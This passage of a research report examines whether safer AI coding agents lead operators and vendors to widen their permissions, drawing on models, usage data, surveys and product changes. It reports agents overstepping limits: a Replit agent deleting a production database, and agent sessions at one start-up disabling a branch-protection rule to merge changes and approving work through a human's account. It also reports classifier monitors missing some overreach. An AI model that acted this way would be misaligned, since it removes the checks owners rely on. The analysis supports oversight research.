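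*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports an experiment with five models, covering 1,200 runs across six kinds of operational work. The runs varied how much pressure the agent was under to reach its goal, whether the constraints on it had degraded, and whether an unsafe action was available. When constraints had degraded and an unsafe action was available, agents lost control in 55% of runs. Neither condition had that effect alone. The conditions were chosen to provoke failure, so the 55% is a poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary use, but it suggests that a record under narrow permissions may understate p under wide ones. In the invented example, if the tenfold improvement shrank to fivefold with the new access, the case where the mean loss doubles would go from a 4% fall in harm to a 92% rise.

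Longer runs can offset an agent's extra care in a similar way. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful error at each step has about a 10% chance of at least one in a run of 100 steps, and a 63% chance in a run of 1,000. An agent that is ten times more careful has about a 10% chance over 1,000 steps, the same as the first agent over 100. These figures assume that errors are independent, which may not be true, because an agent that misreads a file will carry the misreading into its next steps.

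Checks can fail together too. If one check misses 10% of harmful actions and another misses 20%, both miss only 2%, provided their failures are unrelated. If they overlook the same things, the pair can miss as much as 10%, in which case the second check adds nothing. Nagaraj and Lee similarly argue that agents built on one model make errors with a shared cause, so adding more agents doesn't average out the risk. Expected harm might be the same as for a mixed fleet, but harm in the worst year would be higher.

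Lowering L can also affect the other factors. The easy recovery that worries Bhatia and Neuman would lower L, but it could raise p or N by letting agents guess more. They suggest counting each rollback against the reputation score of the agent that caused it.

### How much exposure would a sensible operator choose?

The accounting gives the point at which wider permissions cancel a safety gain, but not whether operators will go that far. In *notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) gives a simple model of this choice, written about an AI lab deciding how powerful a system to release when the danger is a catastrophe that kills everyone. He notes that the mathematics fits anyone who deploys something with a chance of one fixed bad outcome, which includes an operator deciding how much to delegate to an agent.

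Let S be how safe the agent is and C how much the operator delegates to it. The chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−C/S), so it falls as the operator delegates more and rises as the agent gets safer. If there is no disaster, the operator's payoff is C + k, where k is the value of carrying on without an agent. A disaster pays zero. (C is in units of benefit, so one more unit of C means whatever extra delegation is worth one more unit to the operator.) The expected payoff is

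e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Delegating slightly more adds benefit at a rate of e^(−C/S) and loses value through extra risk at a rate of e^(−C/S) × (C + k)/S. The operator should stop where the two are equal, which is where (C + k)/S = 1. So the best choice is

C = S − k

as long as S is greater than k. If it isn't, the agent is too dangerous to be worth using and C is zero. Putting C = S − k back into the first expression gives the chance of avoiding disaster:

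e^(k/S − 1)

If k = 0, doing without the agent is as bad as the disaster. A start-up that will fail unless the agent works might be in this position. Each time S doubles, the operator doubles C, which exactly cancels the gain in safety. The chance of avoiding disaster therefore stays at e^(−1), or about 37%, however safe the agent is.

If k is above 0, the operator has something to lose, as most firms do, and a safer agent makes disaster more likely. With k = 1, raising S from 2 to 4 halves the danger of each unit of delegation, but the operator triples C from 1 to 3, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 61% to 47%. The operator is still better off, since its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9. Customers who would suffer in the disaster are worse off because they get none of that payoff.

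If k is below 0, the operator prefers the disaster to doing without the agent. Trammell's lab would have to think that life without AI is worse than extinction. This preference is easier to imagine in a firm that would go bankrupt without the agent and whose disasters would mostly hurt other people. Such a firm delegates recklessly from the start, and this is the only one of the three cases in which a safer agent makes disaster less likely.

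The percentages come from a formula chosen for convenience, so they are not forecasts. The direction of the results is more reliable, because Trammell shows that it also holds for other survival curves whenever a safety improvement lets the operator delegate some multiple of the old amount at the same risk. Under that condition, he argues, safety work acts like a cut in the price of using the system.

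### Benefits that run out

The model's finding that a more careful agent doesn't reduce total harm depends mostly on the assumption that C can grow without limit. A firm has only so many bugs to fix and invoices to process. The table sets k = 1 and compares an operator who can always benefit from more delegation with one whose benefit is capped at 3 units.

| Safety of the agent (S) | Delegation, no ceiling | Chance of avoiding disaster | Delegation, ceiling of 3 | Chance of avoiding disaster |
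| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

If there is a ceiling on how much an agent can be used, making it more careful lowers the chance of avoiding disaster while the operator is still finding new uses for it, and raises that chance once there are no more uses to add. In Trammell's example, nobody would have boarded aircraft that crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so making planes safe enough to use caused more crashes, and later improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight. He thinks distance from the ceiling also explains why risk compensation seems larger in motor racing than in ordinary driving, since a racing driver nearly always gains by going a little faster.

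One commenter on the post objected that AI developers were not holding back much for the sake of safety, so a safety gain would change their behavior little. Trammell broadly agreed, but expected this to change as systems became more powerful and more dangerous. Operators will also differ in how much they hold back. An operator who approves every command is holding back a lot, so the model predicts that she will loosen her settings considerably for a safer agent. One who already runs an agent in bypass mode on production systems can give it more work but has few permissions left to grant, so most of the safety gain should remain. If this is right, averages over all users would hide most of the effect.

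The ceiling can also rise, because an agent that becomes both safer and more capable has more uses. In the table, if the ceiling for an operator with S = 10 rose from 3 to 9, the operator's chance of avoiding disaster would fall from 74% to 41%.

### Misjudged safety

An operator who overrates the agent's safety delegates too much. If she believes it is twice as safe as it is, she chooses C = 2S − k, and with k = 0 her chance of avoiding disaster is 14% instead of 37%. But overrating the agent by a constant factor doesn't change the direction of the effect, and with k = 0 a further real improvement still leaves the risk unchanged.

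Total harm can rise when an agent's apparent safety grows faster than its real safety. Suppose real safety doubles from 1 to 2 but the operator believes it has quadrupled. With k = 0, she raises C from 1 to 4, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 37% to 14%. An accurate belief would have kept it at 37%. This could easily happen with agents, whose everyday competence is much easier to see than p. Conversely, an operator who notices only half of a real improvement will compensate for less of it, which is why Trammell recommends safety work that people underrate.

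### Losses of different sizes

Trammell considers an all-or-nothing disaster, while most agent failures are small and many are reversible. Greater care can also backfire when losses vary in size. In Srivastava and Sah's model, which allows losses of any size, a firm that minimises its total costs should automate more when the probability of failure falls. They don't work out whether expected losses then rise or fall, but a simple case shows that they can rise.

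Let A be the level of automation, from 0 to 1, and suppose that full automation saves $100 and that a share A² of failures gets past the remaining checks. If unchecked failures would cost $100 on average, the firm saves most by setting A at one half, with an expected loss of $25. If the agent improves so that unchecked failures would cost only $50, the firm does best to automate fully, and the expected loss rises to $50. Halving the cost of unchecked failures again, to $25, brings the expected loss back down to $25, because there is nothing left to automate. This is the same pattern as the U, with no catastrophe in the model. The pattern depends on the figures chosen. If each extra bit of automation saved less than the one before, the firm would loosen its checks more slowly and the loss might never rise.

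Assuming a fixed-size disaster also ignores the effect of access on L. If L, the loss in a disaster, grows in proportion to C, the operator chooses a lower C than if L were fixed. But with k = 0, the best C still doubles whenever S doubles, so the chance of disaster stays the same and the loss from one doubles.

The operator in Trammell's model adjusts at once, but real operators take time to notice that an agent has improved and to change their settings. Until they do, the more careful agent lowers the risk.

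### Taking control back

Operators can also reverse their choice when things go wrong. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a supervisor who can switch between directing the work with AI assistance and letting the agent run alone. In the model, each incident makes further incidents more likely for a while, and checking weakens this effect.

Yan and colleagues first tested whether incidents cluster. In 78 held-out coding-agent sessions containing 52 incidents, a model that took earlier incidents into account predicted the timing of later ones better than a model that ignored them. They found a similar advantage in 9,017 decisions from a benchmark of agents working under competing goals. They call these analyses exploratory, and their labels for the coding incidents are provisional.

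They then trained a supervisor in simulation to balance progress against risk and the cost of human time. Starting from autonomous operation, the human was in charge 46.4% of the time with clustering at its baseline strength, 0.9% with clustering half as strong, and 73.6% with clustering 50% stronger. So when the agent behaved moderately better, the simulated supervisor almost eliminated human control. As the fixed cost of human operation rose from 25% below the baseline to 25% above it, the human share fell from 76.0% to 13.7% and incidents rose, although the agent itself was no worse.

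Unlike Trammell's operator, this supervisor can treat a burst of small failures as a warning and step in before it grows. To do that, she has to see incidents promptly, which the simulation assumes. Yan and colleagues also fix the severity of incidents in advance, so wider access can't make them worse, and they leave out critical incidents that need an immediate override. A single command can delete a production database, as a Replit coding agent's did in July 2025, and there may be no smaller failures beforehand.

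## Do users loosen their oversight as they come to trust an agent?

Users of coding agents loosen their oversight as they gain experience, but nobody has yet shown that they do it because the agent has earned their trust. If people loosen their settings because they have watched an agent behave well, a more careful agent should get wider permissions sooner. If they do it because they are tired of approval prompts, careful and careless agents will end up with much the same permissions.

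### What Anthropic's records show

The best evidence on how oversight changes with experience comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, based on Claude Code usage data. Among people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. The share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Interruptions rose as well. People with around 10 sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

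The growth in long unsupervised runs came from a small share of very long turns. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable too. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may have happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people came back from their holidays with smaller, better-defined work tasks.

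Users also loosen oversight in their settings files, where the change lasts. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that, as of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for Bash, the shell in which the agent runs commands. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can also delete files or send data over the network. The share with a Bash rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two per cent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

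Allow rules are a poor measure of trust, though. A rule stays in the settings file until somebody deletes it, so one that a user added in a hurry still counts months later. Anthropic also published these figures to support its case for auto mode, alongside its finding that users approve 97% of prompts.

### Who is still there after 750 sessions?

Anthropic's curve compares new Claude Code users with people who have used it a great deal, and the two groups may be different kinds of people. Someone who signed up on 19 September and reached 750 sessions by 18 February, when the study came out, averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends.

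An invented example shows how much this could matter. Of 100 new users, 20 always use auto-approve and 80 never do. Fifty of the cautious ones find the prompts too slow and give up. Of those who reach 750 sessions, 20 always auto-approve and 30 never do, so the rate has risen from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. Real users aren't this rigid, and some of the rise in the real data is surely people changing their minds. But the curve can't show how much, because Anthropic did not publish results that follow the same accounts from their first session to their 750th.

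The curve also mixes experience with time. By their 750th session, users may have been using a newer model and a better version of Claude Code than in their first. A third complication, which Anthropic points out, is that new users start with manual approval switched on. Some of them probably never wanted it and took a while to change the setting.

Full auto-approve was on in 20% of sessions by people who had used the agent fewer than 50 times. These users had little chance to learn how it behaves. They may have trusted it because of experience with other tools or what they had heard about it, or they may have thought that nothing on their machine was worth protecting.

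### Did oversight loosen when the models improved?

Anthropic found that the longest agent runs grew smoothly across model releases. If users had responded to better agents by watching them less, the runs should have jumped in length after each release. Anthropic reasons that a trend driven purely by capability would also have jumped, so other things were probably contributing, such as heavy users building trust, people attempting harder tasks, and product improvements. It also concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them.

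This is some evidence that users don't quickly loosen their oversight in response to each new model, but it doesn't rule out a slow response. People need time to notice that an agent has improved, and if some notice in a day and others in a month, a sudden improvement would produce a gradual rise in turn length. Anthropic's chart shows a seven-day rolling average, which spreads any jump over a week. Turn length also depends on things other than oversight. A better model may finish the same work faster, which would shorten turns even as users supervised it less.

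The longest runs got shorter after mid-January, though there is no obvious reason to think the agent became less trustworthy that month. This suggests that run length depends a good deal on the mix of users and tasks.

The user's own skill matters too, because people who know what they want can give an agent more to do at once. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and had a model rate how well each user understood the task. One prompt led to about five agent actions in typical novice sessions and about 12 in expert sessions. Much of that gap reflects differences in the work and the people doing it. After controlling for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point scale was still associated with 9% more actions,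 or about 40% more from bottom to top. This remaining gap can't come from experts using a better model family.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Risk compensation could explain the drop in interventions, but the same drop would occur if staff supervised as closely as before and found less to correct.

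### Have experienced users stopped supervising?

Anthropic thinks users have changed how they oversee agents rather than loosened their oversight. In its account, new users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

The interruption rate supports this up to a point. But the two curves average over everyone at the same level of experience, so the people who interrupt more may not be the ones who auto-approve. A higher rate per turn also doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision, because experienced users' turns may contain more actions. If the turns of new and experienced users differed in length as much as those of novices and experts, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions (5% of turns, five actions each)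 and experienced users 0.75 times (9% of turns, 12 actions each). This is only a rough illustration, since someone experienced with Claude Code can be a novice at the task.

People seem to interrupt agents mostly to get the right result. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help to carry on alone, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about what they needed. Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but someone who interrupts to get the right result might not notice a command that produces that result and also deletes something.

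In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants sensibly adjusted their oversight to the stakes, their available time, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But some stayed involved while checking only surface signs, such as whether the agent had finished or the application ran, and participants did not always notice at the time that their oversight had lapsed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. These shortcuts work well for ordinary errors but would miss an agent that departs from its plan, which is one way agents overreach.

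As Anthropic says, monitoring also suits software better than most work, because people can test code and compare versions before releasing it. Monitoring doesn't help much with actions that take effect at once, such as emailing a customer.

### What developers say about trust

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people for their reasons, which usage records can't show. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Survey respondents chose from options that the researchers had drawn from the interviews.

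| Circumstance | Share of the 107 more willing to grant permission |
| --- | --- |
| The agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| The access has clear bounds | 81.3% |
| They trust the tool or vendor, from experience or reputation | 57.0% |
| Safeguards constrain risky actions | 55.1% |

The two most common answers were about where the agent works and how far it can reach. Trust was chosen much less often. The question also combined trust based on experience with trust based on reputation, so some of the 57% may have seen little of the agent's behaviour themselves.

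Loosening permissions in an isolated environment is also risk compensation, but it may do little harm, because a sandbox that cuts the possible loss to almost nothing makes the break-even factor very high. The developer is worse off only if the sandbox has a security flaw she doesn't know about, or if she gets used to ignoring prompts and keeps doing so outside the sandbox.

Two other answers are about change over time. Of the 107 respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests, and 31.8% said they watch an agent less after it has performed reliably. The second answer is the survey's closest to a direct report of risk compensation. Salerno and colleagues published only totals, so we can't tell how much the two groups overlap.

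The interviews suggest that users can loosen their oversight without coming to trust the agent more. One participant worried about permissions at first but stopped caring because the requests all looked alike. That reflects familiarity with the prompts, and could have happened whether the agent chose its actions well or badly. Another became more trusting as the tools matured, which is closer to risk compensation. A third grew more cautious after reading horror stories about agents, so users may tighten their settings in response to other people's accidents as well as their own.

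Most respondents also had limits: 61.7% said they would never give an agent sensitive data, 56.1% would never grant root or sudo access (full control of a machine), and 23.4% would never let an agent delete files. If people keep to these limits as agents improve, risk compensation should affect the worst losses much less than routine ones.

People may not keep to them in practice. A developer who would refuse any request to open her password file may also have an allow rule for Python. Unless a sandbox or some other control prevents it, the agent can then run a script that reads the file without asking her. She still wants to protect the file, but she didn't consider everything the rule would allow. The survey respondents and the Claude Code users in Anthropic's data are different groups, so nobody knows how many people are in this position, but allow rules are so common that it can't be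 rare.

Salerno and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the survey. Respondents described their own habits, which the researchers did not observe. They were also volunteers, many found through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong feelings about permissions may be overrepresented.

### Fatigue, convenience and deadlines

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from habit, tiredness or the need to finish something. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, planned to ship the code unread if it worked. Another said having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

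*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a new consent tool on 16 people, and only three of them said they normally read permission prompts carefully. Thirteen used "Always Allow" to make prompts go away. But when asked about Claude Code's auto mode, 14 said they would use it only for low-stakes tasks. So people can be wary of letting a model decide what to allow and still click a button that removes the decision altogether. The sample was small, and the researchers were testing their own tool.

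*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and the paper concludes that these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The 80 cases show that some users loosened their settings without believing that the agent was safe. They can't show how dangerous auto-approval is, because the paper collected only incidents and not sessions that went well.

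Long tasks make it impractical to approve every action. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic's explanations are that approving each step is harder when there are many, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. As agents become able to do longer tasks, users could therefore drop approvals even if they don't think the agents are any safer.

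If users loosen their permission settings mostly because of fatigue, convenience and deadlines, they would do so even with a less careful agent, so they will keep the safety gain from a more careful one.

### Experiments that vary how good the AI is

The way to settle this is to randomly give people better or worse AI and see what they do. The closest study is Dell'Acqua's working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability, which he knew from test scores. He randomly gave the recruiters no AI, a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was right about 75% of the time, and told them which they had. They first judged four applications alone and then eight with the AI, learning each time whether they had been right. The main results come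 from the remaining 32, and more accurate recruiters earned a bigger bonus.

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent less time and effort on each application than those with the 75% accurate AI, and were more likely to simply follow its recommendation. Their decisions were also less accurate, so the drop in checking more than offset the benefit of the better AI. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, who could improve on the weaker AI's advice when they made the effort.

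Dell'Acqua has a simple model of why this happens. A recruiter can follow the AI without effort or work to check the application properly, and she checks only when the expected loss from a wrong answer is greater than the effort of checking. Suppose that checking always gives the right answer and that the effort is equivalent to a fifth of what a right answer is worth. She then checks only if the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she always checks and makes no mistakes. If it is right 85% of the time, she stops checking and gets 15% of applicants wrong. In the full model, the AI's confidence varies between applicants, so checking declines gradually. A perfect AI would bring mistakes back down to zero. Accuracy therefore follows a U-shape as the AI improves, much like the one in Trammell's model, and here too people can do best when they underrate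 the AI.

The same reasoning applies to an operator deciding whether to read each command, though with very different numbers. A wrong command can do far more harm than an unsuitable interviewee, which should keep her checking for longer. But harmful commands are much rarer than unsuitable applicants, and checks don't always catch them.

This result may not apply directly to agents. The recruiters worked for an hour with an AI that gave advice but had no access to anything, and they made every final decision themselves. They also knew how accurate the AI was, whereas users of a coding agent have no figure for how often it will do something destructive.

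A smaller study bears more directly on handing over control. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 engineering students seven short videos, along with an AI's answer to a question about each one. After each video, students rated their trust in the AI and chose whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject it, use it and verify the result, or delegate fully.

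When a student's trust was one point above their own average (on a scale from 0 to 4), the odds of choosing a more trusting option were about 15 times higher. However, students gave their trust rating and their choice one after the other, so they may have been trying to be consistent. Students still kept some control in 79% of cases when they rated their trust as high, and they chose full delegation in only 12% of cases overall.

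In a later group, students assigned to see answers with deliberate errors had 83% lower odds of choosing a more trusting option, after adjustment for trust and the other conditions. This fits the 2025 finding on data access, covered earlier, that people grant an agent fewer permissions after it makes a mistake. But the groups were small, and the researchers treat comparisons between them as exploratory.

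The odds of delegating also rose by 22% with each successive video, even after Chiatti and colleagues adjusted for trust, which makes them about 3.3 times higher at the seventh video than at the first. Students therefore grew more willing to hand over control within about fifteen minutes, without reporting more trust in the AI. They may have learned the task, grown comfortable or got tired, and the researchers say they can't tell which from their design. Choosing to delegate had no effect on what happened next, so the students had nothing to lose by it.

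*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three permission systems, with participants supervising a simulated day of an agent's work, but did not vary how careful the agent was. In one system, participants set standing rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues' summary of the experiment reports that they chose "ask" for most of the rules, so people who have not yet faced a stream of prompts do not seem eager to avoid them. Chen and Zhang's experiments, covered earlier, did vary reliability and found more risk-taking with more reliable automation, but they did not measure permissions.

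No experiment seems to have randomly varied how careful an agent is and then recorded the permissions people give it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists it as an open question whether users even perceive an agent's reliability accurately, and calls for studies that follow their trust over time.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could recruit several hundred developers to work with a coding agent for a few weeks on realistic projects that use a copy of a production database. Each developer would start with manual approval and could change any setting at any time. Damage to the database and finishing late would both reduce their pay, so they would have reasons both to keep close oversight and to loosen it.

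The researchers would then randomly vary how often the agent overreaches, for example in one task in ten or one in fifty, while keeping its speed and code quality the same. They would also randomly vary how often it asks for permission. They would measure the settings the developers choose, rather than what the developers say about trust.

| If people loosen because of | The experiment would find |
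| --- | --- |
| Good judgment they have observed | Looser settings with the more careful agent, at the same number of prompts |
| Fatigue | Looser settings as prompts pile up, whichever agent they have |
| Convenience | Looser settings from the first day where prompts are frequent |
| Familiarity | Settings that loosen at the same rate for everyone |
| Who stays a user | Much less loosening once the researchers count the people who dropped out |

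More than one of these could be true, and the design would show how large each effect is. It would need roughly 350 people per version of the agent to detect a difference between 30% and 40% of developers switching off approvals. That is feasible, since Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers for a study of approval prompts.

A further variation would separate the effect of an agent's behaviour from the effect of what people have heard about it. Some developers could see a good record for a careless agent, or a poor record for a careful one. Chiatti and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, a study that shows participants an assistant's past performance before they start, and that also varies time pressure and the stakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) uses a different method that would also work here, in which an adviser argues for the right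 answer in either all or half of the introductory trials. If the record influences developers more than the behaviour does, they will grant permissions based on a vendor's safety claims even when those claims are wrong.

A vendor could run a cheaper experiment with its own customers. It could release a more careful model to a random half of accounts a month early and compare how the two halves change their settings. Nobody would get a worse agent than they have now, and the vendor would already have the data it needs. It would have to avoid other product changes during that month. A new model is usually more capable as well as more careful, so the comparison would measure the response to both at once.

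Neither version could make the failures as rare as real ones. If an agent did something destructive once in 10,000 commands, most developers in the experiment would never see it. The researchers would have to use agents that fail often enough for people to notice, so the results would show how users change permissions in response to mistakes they can see.

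## Do vendors and firms widen access when safeguards improve?

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began turning off approval prompts for many Claude Code users, who previously had to do so themselves. After months of testing, it handed approvals to a second AI model, partly so that agents could work unattended for longer. This is the clearest documented case of a company giving agents more autonomy after improving a safeguard. The change did not necessarily make users less safe, because the prompts were a poor check.

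### From option to default

Auto mode launched in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on Team plans. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026), an administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it. The mode's classifier had let through 17% of a small set of real overreaching actions. Anthropic's engineers recommended the mode to people who would otherwise bypass the permission prompts, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort.

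Auto mode became easier to get over the next few months. *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock*, a post on the developer blog of the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes how access changed for customers who use Claude Code through cloud platforms. From 30 May they could opt in by changing a setting. From 11 July they no longer had to opt in, and anyone who didn't want the mode available had to disable it.

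On 7 August Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans a week later. People who had never chosen a permission mode would see a notice and start in auto mode. Those who had chosen another default might get one prompt asking whether to switch, and pinned defaults would not change. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's computing costs. Enterprise and cloud customers still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to make auto mode their default within about a month.

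On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, on the same three plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them, so the rollout to enterprise customers seems to have taken longer than Anthropic had planned. Anthropic's August safety data covers only Claude Code. Anthropic says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the published tests don't measure how well the mode works in apps that do other kinds of work.

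### Why Anthropic did it

Anthropic's safety argument was that users had come to approve requests out of habit. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people push back when a question seems worth their attention, although they may reject a plan because it is a bad way to build the feature rather than because it is dangerous. In Anthropic's own test, paid testers stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped about nine in ten.

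Anthropic's other argument was about output. It wrote that auto mode lets Claude work on its own for longer, which makes models built for long-running work "more practical to leave running for hours on large tasks". It cited the 25% difference in pull requests and described customers who already used the mode by default. One of them, Garner Health, had set it for all 550 employees and no longer relied on manually maintained lists of allowed commands.

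Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice only affects people who read it and remember it at the right moment, whereas the default applies to everyone who doesn't change it. The classifier's standard rules include blocking production deployments, so users who forget the advice have some protection.

### What other vendors did

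OpenAI reached similar conclusions about approval prompts but didn't change Codex's default behavior. In April 2026 it released Auto-review for Codex, in which a separate agent decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI released it because constant prompts pushed users to switch to Full Access mode, write overly broad rules or approve commands they didn't understand. A sizeable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file gave Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself in bypass mode.

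Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reduction in interruptions with 10,000 agent actions. About 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approves 713 of them and denies seven. In four of those seven cases Codex finds a safer way to continue, so the user hears about only three. They write that this has made OpenAI more confident internally about running long tasks without a person watching.

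OpenAI's documentation describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox and network limits stay the same. Trębacz and colleagues write that it expands what Codex can do without human intervention. Both descriptions are accurate, because the agent can reach only what it could already reach with a person's approval, but it no longer needs a person to give that approval. The potential damage from one action stays about the same, but the agent can take more actions.

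OpenAI's researchers state as a goal that agents with better judgment should get wider permissions. They also write that OpenAI should aim for a future in which people can trust agents like Codex with the same permissions as employees, and they suggest in a footnote that this could happen as soon as late 2026. An operator, by contrast, may loosen her settings after a few good months without ever having planned to.

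In May, Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default, according to the practitioner's blog post *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026). Later that year, OpenAI made Auto-review easier to use and an unreviewed option harder to use. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that a new command-line flag in August let users turn on Auto-review without editing their settings file. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) then described the removal of "--full-auto", a flag that let Codex work in its sandbox without approval prompts and that many people used in scripts.

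GitHub has added options both to loosen and to tighten controls on coding agents. When its Copilot coding agent proposes a change, automated workflows test the change, and those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. Until March 2026 a person had to approve each run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced that administrators could drop that step if they wanted to work faster "despite the risks". GitHub did not claim that a better safeguard justified the change. In June, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) gave enterprise administrators a way to stop their developers from using bypass mode.

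| Vendor | Change in 2026 | What happens if nobody changes a setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Auto mode becomes the default on three plans (August) | A model checks risky actions |
| OpenAI | Auto-review becomes available (April) | The user decides on requests to leave the sandbox |
| GitHub | Administrators can drop approval of workflows (March) | A person approves each run |
| GitHub | Administrators can forbid bypass mode (June) | Developers can use bypass mode |

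Of these changes, only Anthropic's affected people who took no action. So vendors can respond quite differently to better safeguards, even when they agree about what is wrong with prompts.

### What firms allow their agents to do

Most of the evidence about firms comes from vendors. Anthropic chose which customers to describe in its announcement, and a firm that tried auto mode and gave it up would be unlikely to appear there. These accounts show that some firms have made the change, but not how common it is.

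OpenAI also described its internal policy in May (OpenAI, 2026). Its staff use Auto-review, but administrators allow Codex to run only inside its sandbox, which rules out Full Access. Codex can reach approved websites and needs permission for unfamiliar ones. Some restrictions are looser than Codex's defaults. For example, Codex can edit files throughout a developer's main work folder and run certain read-only commands outside the sandbox without asking. OpenAI has therefore made routine work easier while keeping an outer limit that employees cannot change.

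In the independent survey by Salerno and colleagues, just over half of respondents said that safeguards made them more willing to grant permission, but the researchers did not ask administrators about company policy. Only 30.8% said they were more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects. Nobody seems to have independently compared firms' access policies before and after a safeguard improved.

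*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a single firm. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software, and he studied his own team's records. Bashi was preparing for a security audit because prospective clients had asked how it protected their confidential documents. It chose to show the auditor that someone other than the author had to approve every change to the product.

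From 3 October 2026, the rule held for all 263 changes to the main version of the code, excluding routine bot updates. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent of Manji's had submitted through his GitHub account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also showed signs that an agent had worked on them. GitHub recorded all 71 approvals as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. Manji had made some of the decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which.

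The agents also had enough access to switch the rule off. On 25 September one agent session applied the rule to administrators. About an hour later another session lifted it, merged nine changes with its helpers, and then restored it. Manji had written 45 standing corrections to his agents, and 35 of them had no technical control to enforce them.

Bashi's agents were using the lead's account before the team tightened the rule, and they kept using it afterwards, so it isn't clear that Bashi widened access because a safeguard had improved. The case does show that a firm can add a safeguard and then delegate the human part of it to agents. The other engineers' approvals may not be purely human either, since one of them said that agents read the changes and drafted the reviews, which the engineer then checked. Manji's study covers twelve weeks at one company with three engineers, so it can't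 show how many firms do this.

### Has the safety gain been spent on output?

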